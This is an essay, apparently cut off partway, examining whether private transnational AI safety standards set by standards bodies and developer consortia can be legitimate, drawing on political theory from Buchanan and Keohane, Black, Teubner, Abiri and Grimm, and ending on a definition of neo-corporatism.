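# The legitimacy of private transnational AI safety standards

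## What private AI safety standards are, and what would make them legitimate

Private transnational AI safety standards are rules and tests for developing and releasing AI systems safely. Standards bodies, industry groups and AI developers write them, and companies in many countries follow them. They cover how a developer should assess risk, which dangerous abilities it should look for in a model, and what safeguards should be in place before release. The stakes are highest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a few companies build these models and people almost everywhere are affected by them.

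Legislators have tended to write in general terms and leave the detail to others. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper on standard-setting bodies, argues that standards matter because they fill this gap. Declarations promise trustworthy or human-centred AI, and technical standards turn those promises into something an assessor can measure. Whoever decides what score counts as safe enough also decides how much risk the public will bear, and these people usually hold no public office. The question of legitimacy is whether they can still have a right to make that decision.

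### The terms

A standard is a written rule or test offered for voluntary use, even if it later becomes binding. Standards institutes use a narrower definition. HZN, the Croatian Standards Institute, defines a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. That would exclude much of AI safety practice, since a company that publishes its own testing policy has not sought consensus or a recognised body's approval. ISO/IEC 42001 meets both definitions. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists it as the first management-system standard for AI.

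A standards body is an organisation, usually private, that writes standards by a set procedure. One example is the IEEE Standards Association, part of an international engineering society, whose standard IEEE 7001 sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. An industry consortium is a group of companies that work together on a shared problem and answer to one another. It may also publish standards, but it does not need an open procedure or outside members. The leading AI example is the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group of frontier developers. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside the forum.

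Private transnational regulation, the widest of these terms, covers rules that non-state actors make, monitor or enforce with effects in more than one country. *Transnational private regulation* (Verbruggen and Paiement, 2017) suggests that its earliest form may be the medieval law merchant, the rules that traders applied among themselves across borders. *Beyond Taxonomies of Private Authority in Transnational Regulation* (Scott, 2012) explains that a regulatory regime needs a norm, some means of detecting departures from it and some means of correcting them. Publishing a standard therefore does not by itself amount to regulation.

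Microsoft's programme for its suppliers has all of these parts. Under the *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier of AI systems must attest each year that it meets Microsoft's requirements. It must also provide independent assurance, through either an outside assessment against the AI section of those requirements or ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Microsoft's purchasing software checks the supplier's status before any engagement. If a supplier misses its deadline, its status changes from green to red and Microsoft may remove it from the payment system. The *SSPA* web page adds that the programme covers suppliers globally and that a new supplier cannot start work until it has completed the process.

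### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

**Market and contract pressure.** The supplier programme shows the most common way that companies come under pressure to follow a private standard. Scott calls the contract the primary instrument for applying private standards, and explains this with the American scholar Robert Hale's 1923 argument that whoever controls property can attach conditions to its use. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 has no power over a software firm in Kraków, but Microsoft does if the firm wants its business. The standard is not strictly an obligation, because the firm may choose the outside assessment instead of the certificate, but it must accept one of them to keep Microsoft as a customer. Reputation can also create pressure without any contract. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to test frontier models, and TechCentral reports that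 he expects laboratories to volunteer partly because being tested would carry prestige.

**Reference in legislation.** Statutes vary in how strongly they refer to private standards, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is towards the weak end. A large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework, and must describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The provision does not require the developer to follow those standards. According to Lawfare, the revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year.

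European law has gone further. Scott describes a product-safety directive, since replaced, under which a company could show that a product was safe by conforming to voluntary national standards based on European ones. Those who follow European harmonised standards are similarly presumed to comply with the law. Scott also describes a directive on unfair commercial practices under which a trader who publicly claims to be bound by a voluntary code can be penalised for breaking it.

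Private texts also sometimes influence statutes. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a membership organisation of leading banks, wrote a template contract for derivatives trading. Scott recounts that Ireland's legislature exempted derivatives from parts of its gaming law so that the template would be reliably enforceable there, and that an Irish minister said the aim was to attract a major bank. Other countries made similar changes.

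**Trade law.** Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, with some exceptions. A government may therefore have to justify a rule that departs from a standard it did not write.

**Courts.** In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard or an industry's usual practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable, but it is rarely conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, even though most of the trade did the same, because an entire industry may be less careful than it should be. A court that applied this reasoning to AI could treat a developer's failure to run a widely used safety test as evidence of carelessness, but it could also decide that the test itself was too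 lax.

By each of these routes, a standard gets its force from a buyer, a legislature, a group of treaty partners or a judge, rather than from the people who wrote it. Both sides can then easily avoid responsibility. The writers can say that they only offered advice, and the buyer or legislator can say that they deferred to the experts.

### Kinds of legitimacy

"Legitimacy" has two meanings. Normative legitimacy is a justified right to make rules for others. Sociological legitimacy is the belief, among the people affected, that the rule-maker has this right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the sociological sense and distinguishes it from how well an institution performs. Abiri argues that social media platforms gave people much more access to information and to an audience, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the terms of public speech. Meta responded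 with the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes its reasons. In Abiri's account, such bodies can improve how a company uses its power but do not justify its having that power.

People may trust a standards body that has no good claim to its authority, or distrust one that does. Surveys and high adoption rates are therefore evidence that people accept a body's authority, but they don't settle whether that authority is justified. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a voluntary standard works only if people comply with it.

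Political scientists also divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in 1999, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the rules solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase to describe input as government by and of the people and output as government for the people. Scharpf thought both were necessary, but concluded that the Union had to rely on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the collective identity that input legitimacy requires. A private body with worldwide effects is in a worse position because it has no electorate.

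Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by how accountable the decision-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open the process is. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, or the reverse. In their account, good procedure can't make up for poor results or thin participation, but bad procedure can discredit both results and participation.

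This asymmetry is awkward for AI safety. Participation in standard-setting is narrow, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists small and medium-sized firms, Indigenous communities and countries of the Global Majority as under-represented. Results are also hard to interpret, since a test for biological risk may look successful for years only because nobody has attempted an attack. Schmidt and Wood consider throughput indispensable where input is remote and output indeterminate, which fairly describes AI safety. Private bodies therefore have good reason to invest in procedure, even though procedure alone cannot make their standards legitimate.

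### What a constitutional order supplies

A constitutional order is a legal order that authorises public power, limits it, and lets those subject to it challenge and replace its holders. Authorisation means that a rule-maker can identify the law that gives it power. Limits confine that power, so an agency with authority over biological risk cannot use it to police political speech. Rights protect certain interests even against a majority, such as a researcher's freedom to publish and a company's entitlement to a hearing. Judicial review lets an independent court check that rule-makers have legal authority, stay within its limits and respect these rights. The power to revoke lets voters dismiss the people who made a rule and lets a new majority repeal it.

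Verbruggen and Paiement observe that parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and judicial review do not readily apply to private transnational regulation. A private body can copy some of these devices by offering hearings, inviting comments and setting up appeals, much as a public agency would. Scott calls this mirroring. It has value, but a private body that chooses to grant an appeal can usually choose to withdraw it, whereas a citizen is entitled to judicial review whether or not the agency likes it.

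Public lawmaking also has flaws. Legislatures can be slow and badly informed, and they are authorised to govern only within their own borders. A statute in one large market may change what developers release everywhere, even though people abroad had no vote on it.

### One rule, two authors

Suppose a rule bars developers from releasing a frontier model until a test shows that the model gives no substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Biologists can design the test, but they cannot settle by expertise alone how much help is "substantial", because a strict threshold will also block answers that vaccine researchers need, and a loose one exposes the public to more danger.

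In the first case, a parliament makes the rule. A minister introduces a bill, a committee hears from biologists and developers, and members vote on the record. The act requires an agency to set the threshold after public consultation. Voters can identify the people who decide and can remove them. Anyone may object during the consultation or through a member of parliament. A developer can ask a court to find that the agency exceeded its powers under the act or ignored the evidence, and in some legal systems a citizens' group that thinks the threshold is too loose can also sue. The same parliament can repeal the act by majority vote. A researcher in another country has none of these ways to influence or challenge the rule, even though their access to the model depends on the result.

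A consortium of six developers could instead make the same rule, word for word. Safety staff from the member companies would draft the test, and a board with one seat per company would adopt it. The consortium would publish a summary but reasonably withhold the test questions, because they could help an attacker. The people making these decisions would be employees whom only their employers could remove. A member company could object by voting against the rule or by leaving. A biologist who thought the threshold too loose could write a letter, but nobody would have a duty to answer it. A small developer that could not afford the test might sue under competition law, but the court would ask whether the rule harmed competition, and would treat whether it protected the public from disease as a side issue at most.

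The two versions differ most in how the rule can be repealed. The board can drop the rule at its next meeting, perhaps because a rival outside the consortium has just released an untested model. The public cannot make the board keep or drop it. A parliament could pass a law that overrides the consortium's rule, but only within its own territory.

At this stage the rule binds only the consortium's members. Then a cloud provider writes the test into its contracts, and a judge treats it as a measure of reasonable care. A developer in a third country now has to pass the test, even though it never joined the consortium and wasn't consulted. The text of the rule has not changed, and no one made a public decision to make it compulsory.

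The consortium might well produce the better test, because its members know their models and can revise a threshold in weeks. But that argument is about output, and it doesn't settle who gave six companies the right to choose the threshold. Hassabis's plan falls between the two versions. As TechCentral describes it, laboratories would fund the body and the US government would back it. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of entering the American market. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

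### Six questions for any rule-maker

The comparison yields six questions that apply equally to a standards committee and a company's own safety team. They do not cover output, such as whether a test catches dangerous models, because that is a matter of evidence, and good evidence would not show who had the right to set the test.

1. **Who authorised the body?** A statute or a treaty is one kind of answer. An agreement among the companies that will follow the rule is another, and a much weaker one for everybody who did not sign it.
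2. **Who takes part, and who votes?** The two lists often differ, and the cost of taking part can exclude people whom the written procedure would admit.
3. **Are the texts and the reasons public?** Security may justify keeping test questions secret. It seldom justifies withholding the reasons for a threshold.
4. **Who can challenge a rule, and before whom?** An appeal to the authors is worth less than an appeal to someone independent of them.
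5. **How does the rule bind?** The answer may be a contract, a statute, trade law, a court's view of reasonable care, or several of these at once, and it can change while the text stays the same.
6. **Who can revoke it?** This covers the single rule and also the body's authority to make more of them. What counts is whether anyone can do it without the authors' consent.

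## Theories on which private rules can be legitimate without a constitution

Most private standards bodies would do badly on the first of the six questions, because no legislature authorised them. Several political theorists and lawyers think such a body can still have a right to make rules, though they disagree about where the right comes from. Nearly all of them wrote about trade, forestry or multinational companies before frontier AI existed, so applying their arguments to an AI standards body takes some inference.

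### Earning a right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) look for a test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules across borders without a world electorate. They use legitimacy in its normative sense and add that the people subject to the rules must have a reason to comply that does not depend on approving of each rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless.

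They argue that countries need shared institutions but disagree about what justice requires of those institutions. If each country supported only institutions it thought fully just, few institutions would get enough support to work. The standard for legitimacy therefore has to be lower than full justice but high enough to exclude institutions that nobody should support.

They reject three simpler tests. The consent of all states fails as a test because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on and would gain a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but a weak democracy cannot realistically refuse to join the World Trade Organization, and international officials make many decisions far removed from voters. Worldwide democracy would need a global public and a political structure for it to act through, neither of which exists.

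They propose three criteria instead. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. Comparative benefit means that it must provide something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. Institutional integrity means that its conduct must not depart grossly from its own stated procedures and goals. Their example of a failure of integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the most damning charge was that the UN's own overseers had not followed its accountability procedures. An institution's claim to legitimacy gets stronger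 as it meets more of the criteria and meets them more fully, so falling short on one does not always make it illegitimate.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, and ordinary accountability may not help them. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been very accountable, but to its largest donors. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add a requirement of contestation. People outside the institution must be able to dispute who holds it to account, by what standards and in whose interests, and the institution must be able to change those terms. To dispute them, outsiders need public reasons for the institution's more important decisions, and information they can understand and obtain without unreasonable effort or expense. An institution that keeps refusing such information gives outsiders grounds to presume it illegitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance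 Institutions* compares such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car.

To meet this standard, the consortium of six developers with a test for biological risk would have to show that its test protects people at least about as well as any government test that could feasibly replace it. It would have to apply the test to its own members even when a rival was about to release an untested model. It would also have to publish the reasons for its threshold and give a biologist abroad a real opportunity to argue that the consortium should answer to public-health agencies as well as to its members. It could probably keep the test questions secret if somebody independent had seen them.

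Buchanan and Keohane raise a serious objection to their own standard. An institution could respect human rights and benefit everyone while its richest members dominate it and take most of the gains. They reply that people disagree about what fairness requires and how much unfairness destroys legitimacy, so a public standard should help critics argue these questions rather than settle them. This reply is reasonable if the institution has to respond to its critics. But if companies that like the present terms hold all the votes, critics may win the argument without changing those terms.

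The standard also normally requires the continuing consent of democratic, rights-respecting states, which creates a further difficulty for private bodies. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), a critic of the standard, puts this consent first when summarising it in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. The institutions that Buchanan and Keohane had in mind need the consent of states for their design and major actions, whereas a consortium of companies does not. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public, but the governments that could regulate frontier developers are not weak in this sense. A consortium that adopts the three criteria but leaves out consent is using an easier test than Buchanan and Keohane's.

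### Acceptance by audiences and markets

*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) starts instead from the people who accept a rule-maker's authority, and examines how regulators without legal backing win that acceptance. Such a regulator needs people to accept it strongly enough to change what they do. Some accept it because it serves their interests, some because they approve of its goals or procedures, and some because they have stopped imagining an alternative. Black sorts the demands of those who judge it on principle into democratic representation, pursuit of a just goal, expert performance, and respect for legal values such as consistency. Because these demands can conflict, no regulator can be fully legitimate to everyone.

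Black uses the term "legitimacy dilemma" for conflicts between what different groups require before they accept a rule-maker. The conflict is clearest in the choice of who sits on the main committee. Companies will often accept rules only from people with technical expertise, many of whom work in the industry, while campaign groups and governments often want a much wider membership. In AI, developers may distrust a threshold set by people who have never trained a large model, and the public may distrust one set only by people with that experience. An audit won't resolve the conflict because, although it may reassure people who worry about competence, it does little for those who wanted a vote.

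Allies can also demand concessions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Neither would accept its blacklists of countries that failed to comply, so it gave up the blacklists. An AI standards body that wanted a large cloud provider to enforce its tests might face similar demands.

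When different organisations write, monitor and enforce a rule, each can deny responsibility for the others' parts. Black discusses this as the problem of "many hands". One solution is to make a single organisation answer for the whole arrangement. Another is to make every participant answer for all of it. A weaker solution is to make each participant answer only for its own part.

One objection to Black's account is that a regulator might win over every audience with good publicity and still have no right to rule. Black accepts that regulators manage how others see them and says the article does not try to settle when a regulator should count as legitimate, but replies that proposals for making regulators legitimate risk being "simply pipe dreams" if they ignore how regulators and their audiences behave. That seems right, but it limits how much the account can help defenders of private standards.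 An AI standards body could use it to learn which groups it is likely to disappoint, but would need another theory to decide which of them have a right to be satisfied.

The political scientists Steven Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore went further in a 2007 article, arguing that a certification scheme can have political legitimacy even though its authority comes from markets and stakeholders instead of a state. They studied schemes such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests. No law requires companies to join such a scheme. They join at first because buyers prefer certified goods or because campaigners put pressure on them, and the scheme gives companies and outside groups a share in running it. Over time, participants may come to see its rules as appropriate for a community they belong to, and may keep following them even when a cheaper option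 appears. Bernstein and Cashore consider the scheme politically legitimate once this happens.

An AI standards body built on this model would need customers who can tell certified models from uncertified ones and care about the difference, auditors to check compliance, and outside groups with real influence over the rules. Microsoft's supplier programme has market pressure and some independent checking, but it's hard to see its suppliers as a self-governing community, since Microsoft, the single customer, sets the terms.

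This theory's weakness is that a market mostly reflects the preferences of buyers. A hospital has good commercial reasons to want a model that gives accurate advice about drugs. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to misuse for weapons, because most of the harm from such misuse would fall on other people. Bernstein and Cashore can reply that outside groups inside the scheme speak for those people, and Black notes that some consumers do choose goods by how producers treat workers or the environment. This reply works better for timber than for frontier AI. Timber buyers have many suppliers, whereas only a few companies make the most capable models, and a customer who needs one may have no alternative.

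### Agency procedure without a legislature

Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart proposed an answer based more on law in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that much rule-making across borders resembles the work of a government agency, which fills in details and applies general aims to particular cases. National legal systems control agencies largely through procedure. An agency must give notice of a proposed rule, take comments, give reasons for its decision and face independent review. These duties don't require a world legislature, since national courts, treaties and an organisation's own charter can each impose some of them. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart call these duties and the practices that support them global administrative law, and they apply it to private bodies too, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).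 On their view, such duties can make a private body more accountable before anyone has worked out how to make it democratic.

Of the theories here, this one is the easiest to turn into instructions. A standards body would publish its draft threshold for biological risk and give anyone, including people outside its members' countries, enough time to comment. It would publish its answers to the main objections with the final version. A panel that the members could not dismiss would hear complaints and could send the threshold back. Buchanan and Keohane also recommend adapting notice and comment to global institutions, so the two theories overlap a good deal in practice.

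Judicial review depends heavily on the statute that gave an agency its powers. A private standards body has no such statute, so a reviewer has much less to enforce. Black asks which courts would have jurisdiction over a transnational regulator, and in 2008 called moves towards a global administrative law "nascent and rudimentary".

Defenders can answer that a reviewer may still hold a body to its own charter and to general principles of fair procedure. A 1998 trade dispute gives them some support. The United States had restricted shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body faulted the procedure for certifying countries, partly because it gave them no formal hearing and no written reasons for a refusal. The United States therefore owed fair procedure to foreigners who had no vote there. However, this duty came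 from a treaty the United States had signed, and a consortium of developers has signed no such treaty.

Procedure also has limits. A review panel could require the consortium to explain a lax threshold, but would normally have to let it stand if the explanation was adequate. This fits Schmidt and Wood's view that good procedure cannot make up for weak participation or poor results.

### Learning from peers

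Notice and comment works best when a rule-maker already has a fairly clear proposal, but in AI safety nobody may know yet what the right rule is. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen and the legal and social theorist Charles Sabel developed a theory for such conditions. Others usually call the theory democratic experimentalism. Cohen and Sabel applied it across borders in *Global Democracy?* (2005).

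Under this theory, the participants agree on a broad goal and some rough measures of progress. Each then pursues the goal in its own way, reports its results and defends its choices to others who tried something different. After comparing results, they revise the measures and sometimes the goal. Cohen and Sabel argued that people who face similar problems can judge each other's explanations well because they know the alternatives. They thought a duty to explain oneself to such peers can constrain power without a single sovereign. They also hoped that repeated justification across borders might help a global public to form.

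Under this theory, each AI developer would publish a safety policy and also run its own test for biological misuse. Specialists from other companies and outside the industry would examine both the method and the score. A company with an unusually loose threshold would have to defend it to people who had chosen stricter ones. The standards body would collect the results, and every threshold would lapse after a fixed period unless the participants renewed it and gave their reasons.

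Critics can object that companies that review each other are also competitors with a shared interest in light rules, so each has a reason to go easy on the others. Cohen and Sabel can answer that their theory is meant to be democratic, so the people affected, or groups that speak for them, would have to take part in the review.

The theory is harder to apply to rare disasters, because a useless test for biological risk may go years without visibly failing. Developers can learn something from near misses and from staged attacks, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model, but staged attacks only reveal weaknesses that the testers thought to look for. Revising a rule is still better than keeping it fixed, though the participants may have very little evidence to guide them.

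Peer review also needs a way to handle companies that refuse to share information. In later work, Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin suggested that a public authority can threaten to impose a rule nobody wants, so that companies are better off cooperating. This makes the theory more practical, but it also makes the private arrangement depend on a state.

### Can a company have a constitution?

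The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner argues that institutions other than states can have constitutions. *Self-Constitutionalizing TNCs?* (Teubner 2011) examines the codes of conduct of transnational corporations. Some of these codes come from governments and international organisations, such as the guidelines for multinational companies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Companies adopted others "voluntarily" after scandals, hostile press coverage and campaigns by protest groups. Teubner argues that the two kinds together are the beginnings of real constitutions.

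The argument relies partly on the idea that a constitution both gives an institution freedom to act and limits that freedom. Teubner thinks that global economic law freed corporations from national controls over about thirty years, and that the harm corporations caused eventually led to demands for limits. Corporate codes supply some of these limits when they restrict what a company may do to workers or the environment.

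Teubner argues that limits alone do not make a constitution. He uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern behaviour, and secondary rules, which set out how primary rules are identified, interpreted and changed, and who has the power to do so. Many corporate codes contain both, with general principles at the top, rules on monitoring and enforcement in the middle, and concrete instructions at the bottom. For Teubner, secondary rules become constitutional only when they are tied to the company's own reflection on its basic principles, so that the law helps to form the organisation as well as control its conduct.

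On this view, a list of dangerous capabilities in a developer's safety framework would be ordinary primary rules. The framework would come closer to a constitution if it also specified who may interpret the thresholds, how the company may amend them and who decides whether it has broken them, and if these rules shaped how the company makes its basic decisions. Outside pressure would have to continue after the framework was published. Teubner admits that many codes are public relations or attempts to pre-empt regulation, but cites studies in which codes improved working conditions, environmental protection and human rights. Permanent monitoring by non-governmental organisations and binding contracts with certifiers from civil society are probably among the most important conditions for success.

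Teubner's opponents, including the constitutional scholar Dieter Grimm, answer that such codes only bring more law into business life and do not create constitutions. Teubner replies that this is true of codes with only primary rules, but that a code with the fuller structure does what a constitution does. Part of this dispute is about what "constitution" means. A constitutional order lets outsiders remove the people in charge, but a company could meet all of Teubner's conditions without allowing this. *Constitutionalising regulatory governance systems* also treats constitutions as both creating and regulating power, but in its account a constitutional system creates the regulators and then controls them. In Teubner's account, corporations develop their own constitutions under pressure from campaigners who may later move on.

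### Abiri and the missing public author

Abiri does not discuss any of these theorists by name, but the paper supports some of their positions and conflicts with others. The clearest agreement is on contestation. Abiri argues that people affected by consequential AI decisions should be able to challenge them before an impartial reviewer, receive reasons, and get a remedy that can change the rule as well as the outcome. Buchanan and Keohane and the global administrative lawyers want something similar. Abiri adds that the company must not control which cases the reviewer hears or what evidence the reviewer may see.

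Abiri also gives a reason to be cautious about treating acceptance as evidence of legitimacy. He cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made respondents see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. An AI standards body might similarly gain acceptance from numbered clauses and a professional-looking committee, and Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing" when such forms change little in practice.

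The conflict is over who writes the rules. AI developers already write "constitutions" for their models, which are statements of principle that guide the models' behaviour. Abiri's criticism of Meta's Oversight Board applies to these constitutions because they too lack a credible link to any political community. That counts against using Teubner's theory to justify a developer's authority, and against any claim that careful procedure is enough. Abiri would have legislatures or agencies adopt the most consequential rules, or have regulators supervise industry codes. Abiri also doubts that people in different countries would recognise a single global set of rules.

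Buchanan and Keohane could answer that Abiri is writing about sociological legitimacy, while they are writing about normative legitimacy. Abiri also allows for "credible substitutes" for public authorship, which leaves some room for private bodies. But the paper is much easier to read as a case for public supervision than as a defence of private standards.

### The permission behind private rules

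All of these theories treat the private body as the one that has to justify itself. The political scientist Klaus Dieter Wolf has argued that no self-regulation is purely private, because the state always permits it. A state may ask an industry to regulate itself, threaten to legislate if it doesn't, or just leave it alone. In each case, a government that could have made its own rule has let a private one operate.

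If Wolf is right, "nobody authorised it" is rarely a complete answer to the first of the six questions. The six developers still owe the public reasons for their threshold, but the governments that could have set one also owe the public reasons for leaving the choice to the developers. Voters can ask a minister for those reasons even when they have no way to question the consortium. The argument also bears on the problem of democratic consent in Buchanan and Keohane's standard, since continued toleration by democratic governments might count as a weak form of consent.

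Consent inferred from a government's silence would be very weak. Governments leave many things alone because they haven't noticed them, can't agree on a law, or fear that companies will move elsewhere, so silence doesn't show that anyone considered the private rule and approved it. For toleration to come closer to consent, a government would at least have to know what the rule requires, be able to replace it, and periodically review whether to keep it. A statute that names a standards body, sets conditions, and expires unless the legislature renews it would meet this test much better than an absence of legislation.

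A state's responsibility also has to depend on its power to act. The United States can regulate developers based there, and the European Union can set conditions for access to its very large market. A small country with no frontier developer can ban a model within its borders, but it would then lose the model's benefits, and it has little influence over how the developer tests the model. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about weak states in the World Trade Organization, whose consent means less because refusing would harm them so much. It would be odd to say that a small country without a frontier developer permitted the consortium's rule in the way the United States did.

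Even deliberate permission from a powerful democracy does little to make private rules legitimate for a researcher in Nairobi, who has no vote in that decision either and whose government may have no practical way to change it.

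## The constitutional objection and the critique of neo-corporatism

The theories above base the right to make rules on something other than a vote, such as good results, fair procedure or acceptance. Many constitutional lawyers think none of these can replace authority that comes from the people. Their argument has five steps.

1. People are political equals, so nobody starts out with a right to make binding rules for anyone else.
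2. Such a right can come only from the people whom the rules bind, through a procedure that counts them equally.
3. A private standards body has members and customers but no citizens, so no such procedure connects it to the people its rules affect.
4. Neither the expertise of its staff nor the consent of the companies that follow its rules can fill this gap.
5. A private body that makes binding rules therefore has no right to do so, unless a constitutional order has given it that right and can take it back.

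### Members, customers and citizens

Dieter Grimm, a former judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, traces the argument to the American and French revolutions. He explains in *The Achievement of Constitutionalism and its Prospects in a Changed World* that European rulers had accepted legal limits long before 1776, but mostly in agreements with nobles and other privileged groups whose support they needed. These agreements protected only the groups that signed them and did not affect the ruler's inherited right to rule. The American and French constitutions created the right to rule, in the name of the whole people, and allowed no one to hold public power except under the constitution.

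For Grimm, this achievement depends on a clear border between public and private. Private people may pursue their own interests, while the state holds coercive power and must justify its use. A company that shares in public power but keeps the freedom of a private party has that power without the duty to justify how it uses it. It could accept the state's constitutional duties, but then it would no longer be an ordinary private company.

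Members can exert some influence over a standards body by voting, and customers by buying elsewhere. But the other members usually decide who may join, and a customer's influence depends on how much it spends. A citizen's vote doesn't depend on other voters' approval or on spending. Someone who falls ill because a stranger misused an AI model may never have been a member or customer of any organization connected with it.

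Expertise doesn't solve the problem, because it is a reason to listen to people but doesn't give them a right to decide. Grimm warns that if an elite may rule because it understands the common good better than others do, its judgement will override the law whenever the two conflict. A panel of biologists could advise a parliament on a threshold for biological risk without raising this difficulty. But if the panel's authority came from being right, no vote could overrule it, and anyone who disagreed could only try to persuade it.

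The consent of companies is also too narrow to make a standard legitimate. Six developers that agree to a test can give up some of their own freedom, but they can't consent for a start-up that later has to pass the same test or for the people who bear the risk if the test is too lax.

The political scientist Jens Steffek defended another possible substitute when he argued that international institutions can gain legitimacy from the reasons they give for their decisions. The legal theorist Agustín José Menéndez disputed this in a 2004 reply, *No Legitimacy Without Politics*. The biological threshold shows why reasons may not be enough, since two well-informed people can each accept that the other has good reasons and still want different thresholds. Somebody then has to decide, and the loser needs a reason to accept the result. In a democracy, the loser had an equal say and can try to reverse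 the decision at the next election.

The less choice a standard leaves people, the more strongly the constitutional objection applies to it, even if the standard is nominally voluntary. Defenders of private standards can reply that a voluntary standard binds nobody and so needs no special authority. That reply works for a test that developers can ignore without much consequence. It gets weaker as buyers, insurers and courts start to rely on the test, and it fails once a developer has no realistic way to do business without passing.

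### When governments bargain

Grimm is most concerned about governments that make policy by negotiating with private parties. *Can the 'Post-national Constellation' be Re-constitutionalized?* (Grimm 2004) describes two possible outcomes. The parties may agree on a bill that the government then takes to parliament, or the government may drop its plans to regulate after companies promise good behaviour.

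Grimm's 2016 book *Constitutionalism* calls a political system that regularly works this way a "negotiative democracy". Germany's agreements on phasing out nuclear power and reducing carbon dioxide emissions attracted public attention, but many others did not. Such agreements are most common in environmental protection and also cover matters such as product safety and advertising. According to Grimm, no complete list exists, and even the German government has no overview of them.

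Grimm distinguishes these deals from ordinary lobbying. A lobbyist tries to influence a decision that public officials then make alone, whereas in a negotiated deal the companies help to make the decision, without the accountability that a constitution imposes on officials. The government negotiates behind closed doors, only with those who can block its plans, and the opposition has no chance to intervene. If the deal needs a law, the majority parties come under almost irresistible pressure to pass it, and parliament has nothing to vote on if the companies' promise replaces a law.

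People outside the deal also lose the protection of the courts. Suppose a government promised not to legislate as long as developers applied their own biological test. A vaccine researcher who lost access to a model because of the test would have no statute to challenge, and might not know what the government had promised.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had described a similar shift in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). He argued that associations, parties and officials increasingly settled matters among themselves and brought in the public mainly to approve the results. Later, in *Between Facts and Norms*, he allowed the state to act as an adviser or supervisor while others worked out rules. But he insisted that the state must still be able to assert public interests, and that such rules must remain linked to legislation in a "transparent, comprehensible,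 and controllable way" (quoted in Joerges, *Transnational Governance and its Legitimacy Problematics*, 2004). On this view, a government may negotiate with companies if it has a mandate from the legislature and can refuse the deal.

The constitutional objection identifies a real loss, but Grimm, its leading advocate, doesn't think governments can simply stop bargaining. They can't order scientists to make discoveries, and constitutional rights stop them from ordering companies to invest. In other cases they could legislate but lack information that the companies have, which is often true of frontier AI. Grimm therefore suggests a partial remedy of requiring publicity, informing parliament and opening more routes to constitutional review. He concedes that the core of the practice would remain informal, and that formalising it completely would remove what makes it useful.

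Grimm is still less hopeful about rules made across borders. Grimm disputes Teubner's idea of corporate constitutions, arguing that a company with no public authority above it will limit itself only as far as its interests require. Johannes Masing, another former judge of the same court, similarly writes in *Constitutionalism in the Era of Private Power and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022) that no constitution guarantees law and justice in international cooperation, and that an understanding of mutual interests can only soften the rule of the powerful. Grimm would keep democratic states as the main source of legitimacy, including for international organisations.

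### What neo-corporatism means

Political scientists use the term neo-corporatism for arrangements in which selected interest organisations share in making and applying public policy. The standard definition of corporatism comes from Philippe Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), which describes a system with a small number of organisations, each the only one for its part of society. Membership is compulsory, and the organisations don't compete for members. The state recognises or even creates them and gives each the sole right to speak for its group. In return, they accept some control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. Schmitter contrasted this with pluralism, in which groups form freely and compete for influence.

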